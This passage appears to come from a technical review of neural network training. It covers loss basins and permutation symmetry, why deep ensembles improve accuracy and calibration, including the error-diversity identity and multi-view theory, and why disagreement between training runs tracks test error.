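*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) presents an algorithm that reliably finds low-loss paths between networks trained from different seeds, and suggests that all solutions reached by ordinary training may lie in one connected region of low loss. If so, we can't tell whether two networks behave alike from the fact that a path connects them.

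Two networks can compute different functions even if they share a basin, meaning that loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. *Flat oceans* (2026) describes experiments with small networks trained on handwritten digits. The researchers split a partly trained network into copies and trained the copies separately. Along the straight line between most pairs of copies, loss and error stayed low, but the outputs varied appreciably.

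### Reordering the hidden units

Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its output, so much of the apparent distance between separate runs could come from the order of their units. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that if networks are wide enough, reordering their units can put most trained solutions in the same basin.

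Trying every order is impossible. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ equivalent arrangements, and a 50-layer ResNet about $10^{55109}$. Entezari and colleagues therefore tested the conjecture indirectly. They made copies of one trained network with the units randomly reordered, then compared the loss barriers between these copies with the barriers between separately trained networks. Across more than 3,000 trained networks of various widths and depths, the two sets of barriers were very similar. Where a search for better orders lowered the barriers, it lowered them by similar amounts in both sets. For the deeper networks, the search failed in both.

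The researchers took this as support for the conjecture and then considered whether all basins are "basically the same function". Their experiment can't support that idea because it compares barriers, not predictions. The reordered copies agree on every input, while separately trained networks disagree on many, so disagreement rates easily distinguish the two sets even if their barriers match exactly.

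The algebra makes the same point. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W$, adds constants $b$ and applies a function $\sigma$ to each unit separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by $V$. A reordering is a matrix $P$ that moves entries around, and its transpose $P^{\top}$ moves them back. If one replaces $W$, $b$ and $V$ with $PW$, $Pb$ and $VP^{\top}$, the next layer receives

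$$VP^{\top}\sigma(PWx + Pb) = VP^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wx+b) = V\sigma(Wx+b),$$

which is what it received before. So if two runs disagree on 6% of the test images, they still disagree on the same 6% after any reordering. Reordering can explain why the weights of two runs look unrelated, but it can't explain any of their disagreement.

Reordering the units often brings the runs closer to a shared basin. Ainsworth and colleagues devised three ways to find a good order: matching units that respond similarly to the same inputs, matching units with similar weights, and searching for the order that gives the lowest loss halfway between the networks. For networks trained on handwritten digits, all three removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, matching weights removed the barrier between ResNets only when the networks were much wider than usual, and on ImageNet the barrier fell by 67%. They also constructed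 networks that no reordering can connect, which shows that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee a shared basin and that ordinary training favors solutions that can share one.

Later work weakened the idea that reordering reveals one common basin. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that the evidence mostly concerns pairs of networks. Even if networks B and C are each reordered to connect to network A, there may still be a barrier between B and C. In a common basin, all three would be connected at once. They did find that barriers among three networks fell as the networks became wider.

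Very wide networks may not need reordering. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained 20-layer ResNets with 32 times the usual width on CIFAR-10 and averaged the weights of two runs without reordering. The averaged network was only about 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The loss barrier also nearly vanished once the researchers rescaled the averaged network's outputs, which changes its confidence but not its labels.

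They explain this by looking at what each layer computes. In a wide enough network, the output of layer $\ell$ after averaging the weights $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ is approximately

$$f_\ell\!\left(x;\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right) \approx \left(\tfrac12\right)^{\ell}\big(f_\ell(x;\theta_a) + f_\ell(x;\theta_b)\big).$$

At the last layer, this is the sum of the two networks' outputs multiplied by a constant. The constant doesn't affect which class has the highest output, so the averaged network gives nearly the same labels as an ensemble of the two. So the barrier is low because the averaged network combines both functions, which don't have to be the same.

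### Rebuilding an ensemble inside one basin

If networks in one basin can have different functions, an ensemble might not need separate basins to be diverse. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested this by trying to match a deep ensemble with networks confined to one basin. The researchers measured success mainly by ensemble accuracy, since averaging the predictions of networks that disagree usually improves accuracy. Every ensemble had five members. To check that the members shared a basin, the researchers blended their weights in random proportions and measured how much accuracy the blends lost.

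One approach reordered the units of five separate runs, which left the ensemble's accuracy unchanged but didn't bring the runs into one basin. Even when an algorithm aligned all five networks jointly, the blends lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 41 on CIFAR-100 and 45 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Three other methods did keep the members in one basin, or very nearly:

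- **Continued run:** train one network, then keep training at a constant learning rate and save a copy at regular intervals.
- **Split run:** train one network for part of the usual time, then make five copies and finish training each with a different data order.
- **Split run with imitation:** do the same, but also train each copy to reproduce the probabilities of a different network from an existing deep ensemble. This kind of imitation is called distillation.

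The table gives the test accuracies for 20-layer ResNets.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single network from separate runs | 93.01% | 73.44% | 55.36% |
| Separate runs | 94.43% | 78.15% | 62.85% |
| Continued run | 94.00% | 74.95% | 58.36% |
| Split run | 94.17% | 75.92% | 59.83% |
| Split run with imitation | 94.46% | 77.56% | 62.61% |

Without imitation, the ensembles confined to one basin performed almost as well as ensembles of separate runs on CIFAR-10 but clearly worse on the harder datasets. Splitting the run earlier made the members more diverse but less likely to share a basin. Imitation almost closed the gap with separate runs. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough diversity for a strong ensemble, though that diversity may be hard to find without first learning from other basins.

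Their figures support a weaker conclusion about diversity than about accuracy, because much of the improvement comes from imitation making each member more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the average member of the imitating ensemble had an accuracy of 75.33%, and averaging added 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 without imitation and 4.7 for separate runs. The researchers also trained separate runs with the same imitation. Those members were nearly as accurate (75.20%), and averaging added 3.2 points. Members from separate basins still seem to complement each other more, even when the final accuracies are close.

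The gap also stayed wider for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Imitation reduced the difference that remained after a split run by between a third and about three fifths.

The good results inside one basin don't contradict the findings of Fort and colleagues, whose four methods all start from a fully trained network. Lion and colleagues split their runs much earlier, for example after 10 of 110 epochs on CIFAR-10, and their most successful method also uses networks from other basins.

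A basin can thus contain different functions, but networks in the same basin still tend to be more alike. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on different parts of a dataset. Networks that ended in the same basin made the same mistakes more often than those in different basins. The angle between two networks' weights was again a poor predictor of whether they shared a basin. Some simple networks had nearly orthogonal weights but still shared a basin, while some deeper ones had similar weights but a barrier between them.

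### Ensembles that share most of their weights

BatchEnsemble is a method for getting several networks at almost the cost of one. All members share a matrix of weights $W$ in each layer, and member $i$ has two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$, that rescale its rows and columns. The weight in row $j$ and column $k$ becomes

$$W_{jk}\; r_{i,j}\; s_{i,k}.$$

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the shared matrix has 262,144 weights, and each member adds only 1,024 of its own. The members can therefore differ only in how they rescale the shared weights.

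In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested whether BatchEnsemble members learn different functions. They trained a small network with four members on handwritten digits and compared it with four separate runs. The separate runs disagreed substantially, but the BatchEnsemble members almost never did, even on distorted digits and pictures of clothing. The cosine similarity of the members' weights was close to 1.

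The researchers also trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, with four members in each ensemble. Separate runs needed 44.7 million weights in total and reached 95.2% accuracy. BatchEnsemble needed 11.2 million and reached 93.8%, slightly below the 94.1% of a single network. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members, averaged over the members rather than summed, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Fort and colleagues.

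| Test images | Separate runs | Dropout | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| SVHN | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

The predictions of BatchEnsemble members differed far less than even those of the variants that dropout produces from one trained network. This result comes from fairly small networks trained for 75 epochs. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better accuracy with larger networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs, but it didn't measure how much the members' predictions differed.

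## Why does averaging networks that disagree improve predictions?

Separate runs of one recipe learn different functions, so each run gets some inputs right that others get wrong. Averaging their probabilities therefore usually gives a better classifier than any one of them. Researchers had long combined neural networks to gain a few points of accuracy when Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the deep ensemble as a simple way to get more trustworthy probabilities as well. The procedure is short:

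1. Choose one architecture, one training set and the number of networks, $M$. Five is the recommended default.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights and its own data order, and train it on the whole training set, independently of the others.
3. For a new input $x$, average the networks' probabilities for each class $y$, and choose the class with the highest average:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x).$$

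Older ensembles, especially those of decision trees, often get their diversity from resampling the data, which is called bagging. Each member trains on $N$ examples drawn with replacement from the original $N$. A given example is left out with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37% for large $N$, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging is worthwhile if the training procedure has no randomness, because the members would otherwise be identical, but neural networks already differ through their random seeds. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, attribute this mainly to how much the performance of deep networks drops when they lose training data.

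On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the effect of adding networks one by one. The table shows the log loss, the usual loss for classifiers, averaged over the test images.

| Networks | Test error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Adding the second network accounts for about half of the total improvement in test error, while the last five together contribute less than half a point. Computation, however, keeps growing in proportion to the number of networks, so ten networks take ten times as much to train and use as one.

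### Ensemble error equals average error minus diversity

Krogh and Vedelsby published the basic explanation in 1995, for models that predict a number and a score that squares the error. Let $f_1,\dots,f_M$ be the members' predictions for one input, $\bar f$ their average and $y$ the true value. The distance from a member to the truth is the distance from the member to the average plus the distance from the average to the truth. Squaring this sum gives

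$$(f_m-y)^2 = (f_m-\bar f)^2 + 2(f_m-\bar f)(\bar f-y) + (\bar f-y)^2.$$

Now average both sides over the members. The middle term vanishes, because the deviations from an average add up to zero. Moving the first term to the other side leaves

$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(f_m-y)^2}_{\text{average member error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(f_m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

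Suppose two networks predict 4 and 8 and the truth is 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The ensemble predicts the mean, 6. Each network's prediction is 2 away from 6, so the diversity, which is the average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction, is 4. The ensemble's squared error is the average squared error minus the diversity, or 5 − 4 = 1.

Diversity can't be negative, so the ensemble's error is never higher than the average error of its members. This holds on every input and doesn't require the errors to be independent. But the ensemble doesn't always beat its best member. In the example, it ties with the network that predicted 4.

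More diversity does not always reduce the ensemble error. If the two predictions move apart to 3 and 9, the diversity rises from 4 to 9, but the average error also rises, from 5 to 10, so the ensemble error is still 1.

The same algebra works for classifiers under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the ensemble's improvement over its average member equals the variance of the members' probabilities under this score. Under the log loss, the improvement can't be negative either, though it isn't exactly a variance. For example, if two networks give the correct class probabilities of 90% and 30%, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with an average of 0.65. The averaged probability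 of 60% has a loss of 0.51.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove exact decompositions of this kind for a wide range of losses. They conclude that developers should balance diversity against the other sources of error rather than simply maximize it. Accuracy, which counts each label as right or wrong, has no such additive decomposition.

### When classifiers vote

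With accuracy, disagreement can even do harm. Suppose three cat-or-dog classifiers each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 24.3\%$, so the vote is right 97.2% of the time. If they all miss the same images, the vote is right 90% of the time and two of the classifiers are redundant. Other overlaps are possible too:

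| How the misses overlap | Disagreement rate of each pair | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three miss the same 100 images | 0% | 90% |
| Exactly two miss each of 150 images | 10% | 85% |
| Independent misses | 18% | 97.2% |
| Exactly one misses each of 300 images | 20% | 100% |

When the classifiers always make their mistakes in pairs, the vote is less accurate than any of them, even though they disagree on 10% of the images. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, exclude such cases with a condition they call competence. Let $W$ be the share of members that mislabel an input. An ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ from 0 to ½,

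$$\Pr[t \le W < \tfrac12] \;\ge\; \Pr[\tfrac12 \le W \le 1-t].$$

Theisen and colleagues call an ensemble competent if, roughly, the right answer narrowly wins the vote at least as often as it narrowly loses. They prove that the vote of a competent ensemble is at least as accurate as its members are on average, and the condition held in their tests on held-out data.

They then ask how much a vote gains. Let $r$ be the expected disagreement rate divided by the average test error, and let $g$ be the share of the average error that voting removes. For a competent ensemble and $K$ classes,

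$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,r - \frac{3K-4}{K} \;\le\; g \;\le\; r.$$

With two classes, the lower limit is $r-1$. If the average error is 10% and the disagreement rate is 4%, then $r$ is 0.4 and voting can remove at most 40% of the error. If the disagreement rate is 15%, then $r$ is 1.5 and voting must remove at least half. For networks with an average error of 3%, a 4% disagreement rate would make $r$ about 1.33, and voting would have to remove at least a third of the error.

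For typical image networks, these limits are too wide to be very useful. The CIFAR-10 networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues have an $r$ of about 0.95, so under the theorem, voting could remove anywhere from none of the error to 95% of it. However, Theisen and colleagues measured eight combinations of data and model and found that $g$ rose almost linearly with $r$, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six and about 0.8 in the other two.

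They also found that voting helps less once networks are large enough to fit every training example perfectly. In 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with various widths and batch sizes, $r$ was high at the point where a perfect fit first became possible and fell quickly beyond it. The ratio was also below 1 for 25 copies of the language model BERT on all seven text tasks they tried. A decision tree, however, stops growing once it fits its training data, so it can't get much larger than a perfect fit requires, which helps explain why combining trees works so reliably.

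### Gains in accuracy and calibration

Averaging can improve test accuracy even when each network fits its training data almost perfectly. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten ResNets of the same type to almost 100% training accuracy. Averaging them raised test accuracy from 95.2% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4% to 81.1% on CIFAR-100, removing about 23% and 20% of the errors. Averaged predictions also vary less between training runs than a single network's predictions do, so ensembles reduce churn.

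Averaging often improves calibration because single networks tend to be overconfident. If one network assigns a 98% probability to cat and another assigns 98% to dog, the average is 50% for each, which much better reflects how uncertain we should be given both predictions.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether this still holds when the images change. They trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage increased, but the ensembles remained the most accurate and, under heavier damage, were the best calibrated.

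One competing method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on undamaged images, but its calibration worsened quickly as the damage grew, because the constant was right only for the kind of data used to choose it.

The ensembles also did well on news texts and on a set of 37 million online advertisements. On handwritten digits, however, a method that learns a probability distribution over the weights did better than the ensembles on shifted images. In the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensembles once the researchers had scrambled more than 60% of the categorical entries. Larger ensembles of up to 50 networks helped somewhat on CIFAR-10, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

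Averaging can also make confidence too low, particularly if each member was already well calibrated. Fredsgaard and Schmidt therefore compared tuning each network separately with tuning the ensemble jointly, on image, graph, table and text data. Joint tuning generally matched or improved the results. The benefits were clearest for choosing when to stop training and for temperature scaling, and less clear for weight decay. This fits the error-diversity identity, since a setting that slightly raises each network's error can still improve the ensemble if it increases diversity by more.

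Researchers still use deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates. They also rate some methods that need much less computation as top-tier at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. These methods use a single network and measure how far an input lies from the training data.

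### The multi-view theory

The error-diversity identity shows that useful differences between networks lower the loss, but it doesn't explain where those differences come from. Averaging can also lower the loss without improving accuracy, as Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate with networks that guess at random. They also found that ensembles generally didn't improve accuracy on synthetic data drawn from bell curves, whichever type of network they used. They concluded that something about the structure of real data makes ensembles work.

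Their explanation is that many images contain several features, or views, each enough to identify the class. One can recognize a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, but some photographs don't show all of these. A photograph taken from the front may not show the wheels.

In the simplest version, there are two classes with two features each. Of the images in a class, 80% contain both of its features at full strength, 10% contain only the first and 10% only the second. Every image also contains a faint trace of one of the other class's features, at a tenth of full strength. Training then goes through two stages:

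1. The network quickly learns one feature for each class. Which one it learns depends on the random starting weights. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images, which then contribute almost nothing to further changes in the weights.
2. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the second feature. It memorizes them instead, using irrelevant noise in each image.

The finished network has 100% training accuracy but only 90% test accuracy, because memorized noise doesn't help with new images. Another run may learn the other feature and fail on a different 10%. If each feature is equally likely, the chance that five runs all learn the same one for a given class is 1 in 16, and for ten runs it is 1 in 512.

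This account also explains why averaging can do better than voting. If an image contains only the first feature of its class, and only one network in an ensemble of five has learned that feature, that network adds about 1 to the total score for the correct class. The faint trace of the other class adds at most 0.1 per network, or 0.5 in total. The correct class therefore has the higher average score, although it could lose a vote by four to one.

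Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version for a large number of classes. If a small share $\mu$ of the images show only one strong feature, a single network reaches perfect training accuracy with a test error of between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$. The average of a fairly small number of networks has an error of at most $0.01\mu$. The proof makes strong assumptions:

- Each class has two features, and all features point in mutually perpendicular directions.
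- An image consists of many patches. Each feature occupies only a few of them, and the rest contain noise and weak traces of features.
- The training labels contain no errors.
- The single-feature images are numerous enough to occur in every class but too rare to teach the second feature.
- The network has two layers, a smooth version of a common activation function and random starting weights. It learns by gradient descent on the full training set.
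- The ensemble averages raw scores, before the step that turns them into probabilities.

The theory also explains why distillation works when a single network is trained to imitate an ensemble. The ensemble assigns small probabilities to other classes whose features are faintly present in an image, as when a car's headlight looks slightly like a cat's eye. To reproduce those probabilities, the single network has to learn features it didn't need for getting the labels right. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, distillation raised a single network's accuracy from 76.4% to 79.0%, closing more than half of the gap to the ensemble.

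When the ten networks were trained together as one large model, with their outputs added up, accuracy was only 73.2%, worse than one of them alone. According to the theory, once any part of the joint model has learned one feature of a class, the other parts get little training signal. The ensemble's benefit therefore depends on training its members separately.

Other experiments support the idea of redundant features less directly. Heat maps of ten ResNets showed that they relied on different parts of the same car. The researchers also trained new networks on the intermediate outputs of an existing one, giving each only an eighth of the available channels. In one such test on CIFAR-100, the average accuracy of a single network fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but the ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. This is expected if different channels carry different features that are each sufficient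 to classify an image. But it doesn't establish that deep networks learn in the two stages that the proof describes for a two-layer network.

### Can one larger network do the same?

If an ensemble works by collecting more features, a large enough single network might collect them too. In Allen-Zhu and Li's CIFAR-100 experiments, for example, one network of the same depth but five times the width reached 81.5% accuracy, slightly more than the ensemble of ten narrow ones. It has more weights than all ten together, since the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width.

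Abe and colleagues asked in 2022 whether diversity gives ensembles anything that a larger network lacks, starting with their uncertainty on unfamiliar images. They measured a network's uncertainty as $U = 1 - \sum_c p(c)^2$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble,

$$U(\text{average prediction}) = \text{variance between members} + \text{average } U \text{ of the members}.$$

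If one network gives cat 90% and dog 10%, and another gives each 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance between their predictions is 0.08, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42.

The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images because each member was already less certain about them. When the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the single networks were equally uncertain, the variance between members was almost the same, so disagreement gave little warning beyond the single networks' own uncertainty.

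Disagreement also leaves out the second term of the sum, the members' own uncertainty. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) simulated a reviewer who can check only 10% of a classifier's decisions. When the decisions were chosen by disagreement alone, the reviewer found a share of the errors 13 to 65 percentage points lower than when they were chosen by entropy, a measure of how spread out the averaged probabilities are.

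Abe and colleagues next compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network that had the same Brier score on CIFAR-10. The two also scored the same on a newly collected test set. They improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and the correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the new ones.

To test robustness more broadly, they plotted accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on unfamiliar ones for many networks. Single networks fell close to a line, and ensembles fell on the same line. So an ensemble is more accurate than its members on unfamiliar images, but only by about as much as its accuracy on familiar images would predict.

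This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in their networks and found no improvement under medium or heavy damage. But they didn't choose the wider networks to match the ensemble's accuracy, whereas Abe and colleagues compared models that started out equally accurate. Probably both are right, and a wider network has the benefits of an ensemble only if it matches the ensemble's ordinary accuracy. That isn't always easy, so ensembles are still a dependable way to improve an existing training recipe.

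### Forcing networks to disagree more

Diversity lowers an ensemble's error, so training the members to differ might help. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* by training 574 ensembles. They trained the members jointly, with a loss term that rewarded or penalized differences between their predictions, using four measures of diversity.

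Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no clear effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three 18-layer ResNets fell from 71.5% with no reward for diversity to 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one. Of 149 ensembles of large networks, 74% did at least as well when diversity was penalized.

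Rewarding disagreement can make an ensemble of strong classifiers worse because it also changes predictions that were already correct. A strong network is confident and correct on most inputs. If all the members give the right class a probability of 99%, they can differ more only if at least one of them lowers that probability, which makes the average worse. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images that the reward affected most strongly. Small networks make more uncertain or wrong predictions, which disagreement can improve. The reward also helped large ensembles that predict numbers, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

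Diversity can also come from combining different architectures, which doesn't require weakening any of the networks. In a study of more than 1,000 ensembles built from a pool of trained networks, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture when their members were equally good on average. Using stronger members helped much more, even though strong networks made very similar predictions.

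### Ensembles of diffusion models

Averaging has helped image generators less than it has helped classifiers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until an image emerges. At each step, a network estimates the direction in which to change the picture. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained several such networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces, and averaged their estimates at every step.

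The training loss for these networks is a squared error, so the error-diversity identity applies to it. As expected, the ensembles had a lower loss than their average member, though only slightly. The generated images improved little or not at all on standard scores of realism. In one test on faces, the ensemble beat its average member but not its best one. Other ways of combining the estimates, such as taking the median, didn't reliably help either.

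One likely reason is that the networks lack diversity. The researchers cite earlier evidence that diffusion models trained from different starting weights tend to learn similar functions and produce similar images from the same noise. The other is that a lower training loss may not make images look more realistic, so a reduction in error may not be visible. They found a small benefit from picking one network at random for each image instead of averaging, but only when the networks complemented each other well enough.

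## Why is the disagreement between two runs so close to their test error?

The CIFAR-10 networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues mislabeled 6.0% of the test images and disagreed on 5.7%. Their CIFAR-100 networks mislabeled 26.7% and disagreed on 26.8%. Two networks with these error rates could have disagreed on anywhere from 0 to 12% of the images on CIFAR-10, and from 0 to 53% on CIFAR-100. If the match between disagreement and error were reliable, one could estimate a network's test error from unlabeled data.

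Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) described this match for networks trained on separate data in *Distributional Generalization*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each of two non-overlapping subsets of the CIFAR-10 training data and compared the two networks on the test images. They repeated this with training sets of different sizes and with CIFAR-100. The two networks agreed with each other about as often as each agreed with the correct labels. The same was roughly true of kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, and of decision trees on 92 small datasets.

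This is odd. If two networks were each right on half the images of a ten-class problem and their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 25% of the images and would happen to choose the same wrong label on about 3% more, so they would agree on 28%. If they had learned the same function, they would agree on 100%. In practice such networks agree on about 50%, and the bounds don't explain why.

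### Runs that share their training data

Two networks trained on different images can be expected to make different mistakes, so Jiang and colleagues also compared networks trained on the same images. They trained ResNets and simpler networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN until the networks fit all or nearly all of their training labels. The two runs in each pair had the same settings but differed in their training data, their starting weights, the order of their data, or both data and starting weights. The table gives average results for 18-layer ResNets trained on 10,000 images.

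| What differed between the runs | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

The disagreement rate is slightly above the test error when the two networks train on separate data, and 9–13% below it when they train on the same data. One might expect a much larger drop with shared data, since both networks have seen exactly the same examples. Across all the settings tested, the disagreement rate with shared data was typically between 77% and 100% of the test error.

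Jiang and colleagues named the idealized version of this pattern the generalization disagreement equality. It holds for a training recipe if, averaged over independent runs $h$ and $h'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr[h(X)\neq h'(X)]\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr[h(X)\neq Y]\big].$$

They also varied the width, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and augmentation, and found that settings with higher test error had higher disagreement rates. For CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in starting weights, a linear fit of test error on disagreement rate accounted for 98% of the variation in test error. For runs that differed only in data order, it accounted for 94%. Part of this correlation comes from augmentation, which splits the networks into a more accurate and a less accurate group. Within each group, the two figures were about 90% and 73%, respectively.

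What the equality requires becomes clearer if one sorts the errors by what the other run does. Let $a$ be the share of images that one run mislabels and the other gets right, which is on average the same for both runs. Let $b$ be the share on which both give the same wrong label, and $c$ the share on which they give different wrong labels. Then

$$\text{test error} = a + b + c, \qquad \text{disagreement rate} = 2a + c,$$

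and the two are equal exactly when $a = b$. So whenever one run makes a mistake, the other must be as likely to be right as to repeat that very mistake. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, $a$ was about 2.5% and $b$ about 2.8%.

Their ImageNet networks, by contrast, mislabeled 24.0% of the images but disagreed on only 15.2%, with $a$ at about 4.5% and $b$ at about 13%. When one of these networks was wrong, the other was roughly three times as likely to repeat the mistake as to give the right answer. The iNaturalist networks also disagreed much less often than they erred, with a disagreement rate of 27% and an error of 39%. Jiang and colleagues also found a larger deviation when they trained fully connected networks on all of MNIST, though it disappeared when they used only 2,000 training images. The equality is therefore a good approximation only for some training recipes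 and datasets.

### Why easy and hopeless images don't explain it

Test error and disagreement would be equal if every image were either easy, so that every run labels it correctly, or hopeless, so that every run picks one of the $K$ classes at random. Runs never err or disagree on easy images. On a hopeless image, a run matches the correct label with probability $1/K$ and matches another run's guess with the same probability, so error and disagreement are equal on every image. For a ten-class problem with a test error of 33.6%, about 37% of the images would have to be hopeless.

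Nakkiran and Bansal tested this explanation by training 100 ResNets on random sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and counting how many networks labeled each test image correctly. If the explanation were right, the count should be close to 100 for easy images and close to 10 for images the networks can only guess at. The counts didn't cluster at these two values, and Jiang and colleagues later found the same for their own networks.

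Without this strict division, error and disagreement can match on average while differing on individual images. Nakkiran and Bansal found this when they trained 5,000 pairs of kernel classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each. For every test image, they compared the probability that a classifier was right with the probability that a pair agreed. Averaged over all images, the two probabilities differed by only 0.8 percentage points. On a typical image they differed by about 13 points, and either could be the larger. An explanation of the near-equality therefore has to account for why these differences cancel in the average.

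### How calibration produces the equality

Jiang and colleagues proved that the differences between disagreement and test error cancel if the runs' votes are well calibrated. A class's vote share on an input is the fraction of a very large number of training runs that would predict that class. This share is treated as the confidence in the class. Each run contributes only its predicted label, unlike the members of a deep ensemble.

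Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and take all the inputs on which a share $q$ of the runs predicts class 0. By the same reasoning as in Madani and colleagues' two-class formula,

$$\text{disagreement} = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

If the votes are calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs really belongs to class 0. On those, a run is wrong when it predicts 1, which has probability $1-q$. The remaining share $1-q$ belongs to class 1, and there a run is wrong with probability $q$. So

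$$\text{test error} = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

The same is true at every value of $q$, and therefore over all inputs together.

With $q = 0.8$, the disagreement and error rates are both 0.32 on average, but they differ on each individual input. A run is wrong with probability 0.2 if the input belongs to class 0 and 0.8 if it belongs to class 1, so disagreement is higher than the error in the first case and lower in the second. Because the predictions are calibrated, 80% of these inputs belong to class 0, and the average error is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$.

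Now suppose that the votes are overconfident, and only 60% of the inputs with $q=0.8$ belong to class 0. The runs vote as before, so disagreement is still 0.32. The error rises to $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.44$. If the true share of class 0 is $t$, a little algebra gives

$$\text{test error} - \text{disagreement} = (q-t)(2q-1).$$

The disagreement rate therefore underestimates the error when the votes are overconfident and overestimates it when they are underconfident. This also holds on average with more classes. In the table above, the votes of runs that shared their training data must therefore have been somewhat overconfident, which makes sense if the shared data led the runs to make the same mistakes.

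The proof works because, among inputs with the same vote share, the correct labels are distributed just like the labels the runs predict. Comparing a run with the correct label is then statistically the same as comparing it with another run. The proof doesn't involve neural networks, seeds or any particular kind of data.

### Calibration with many classes

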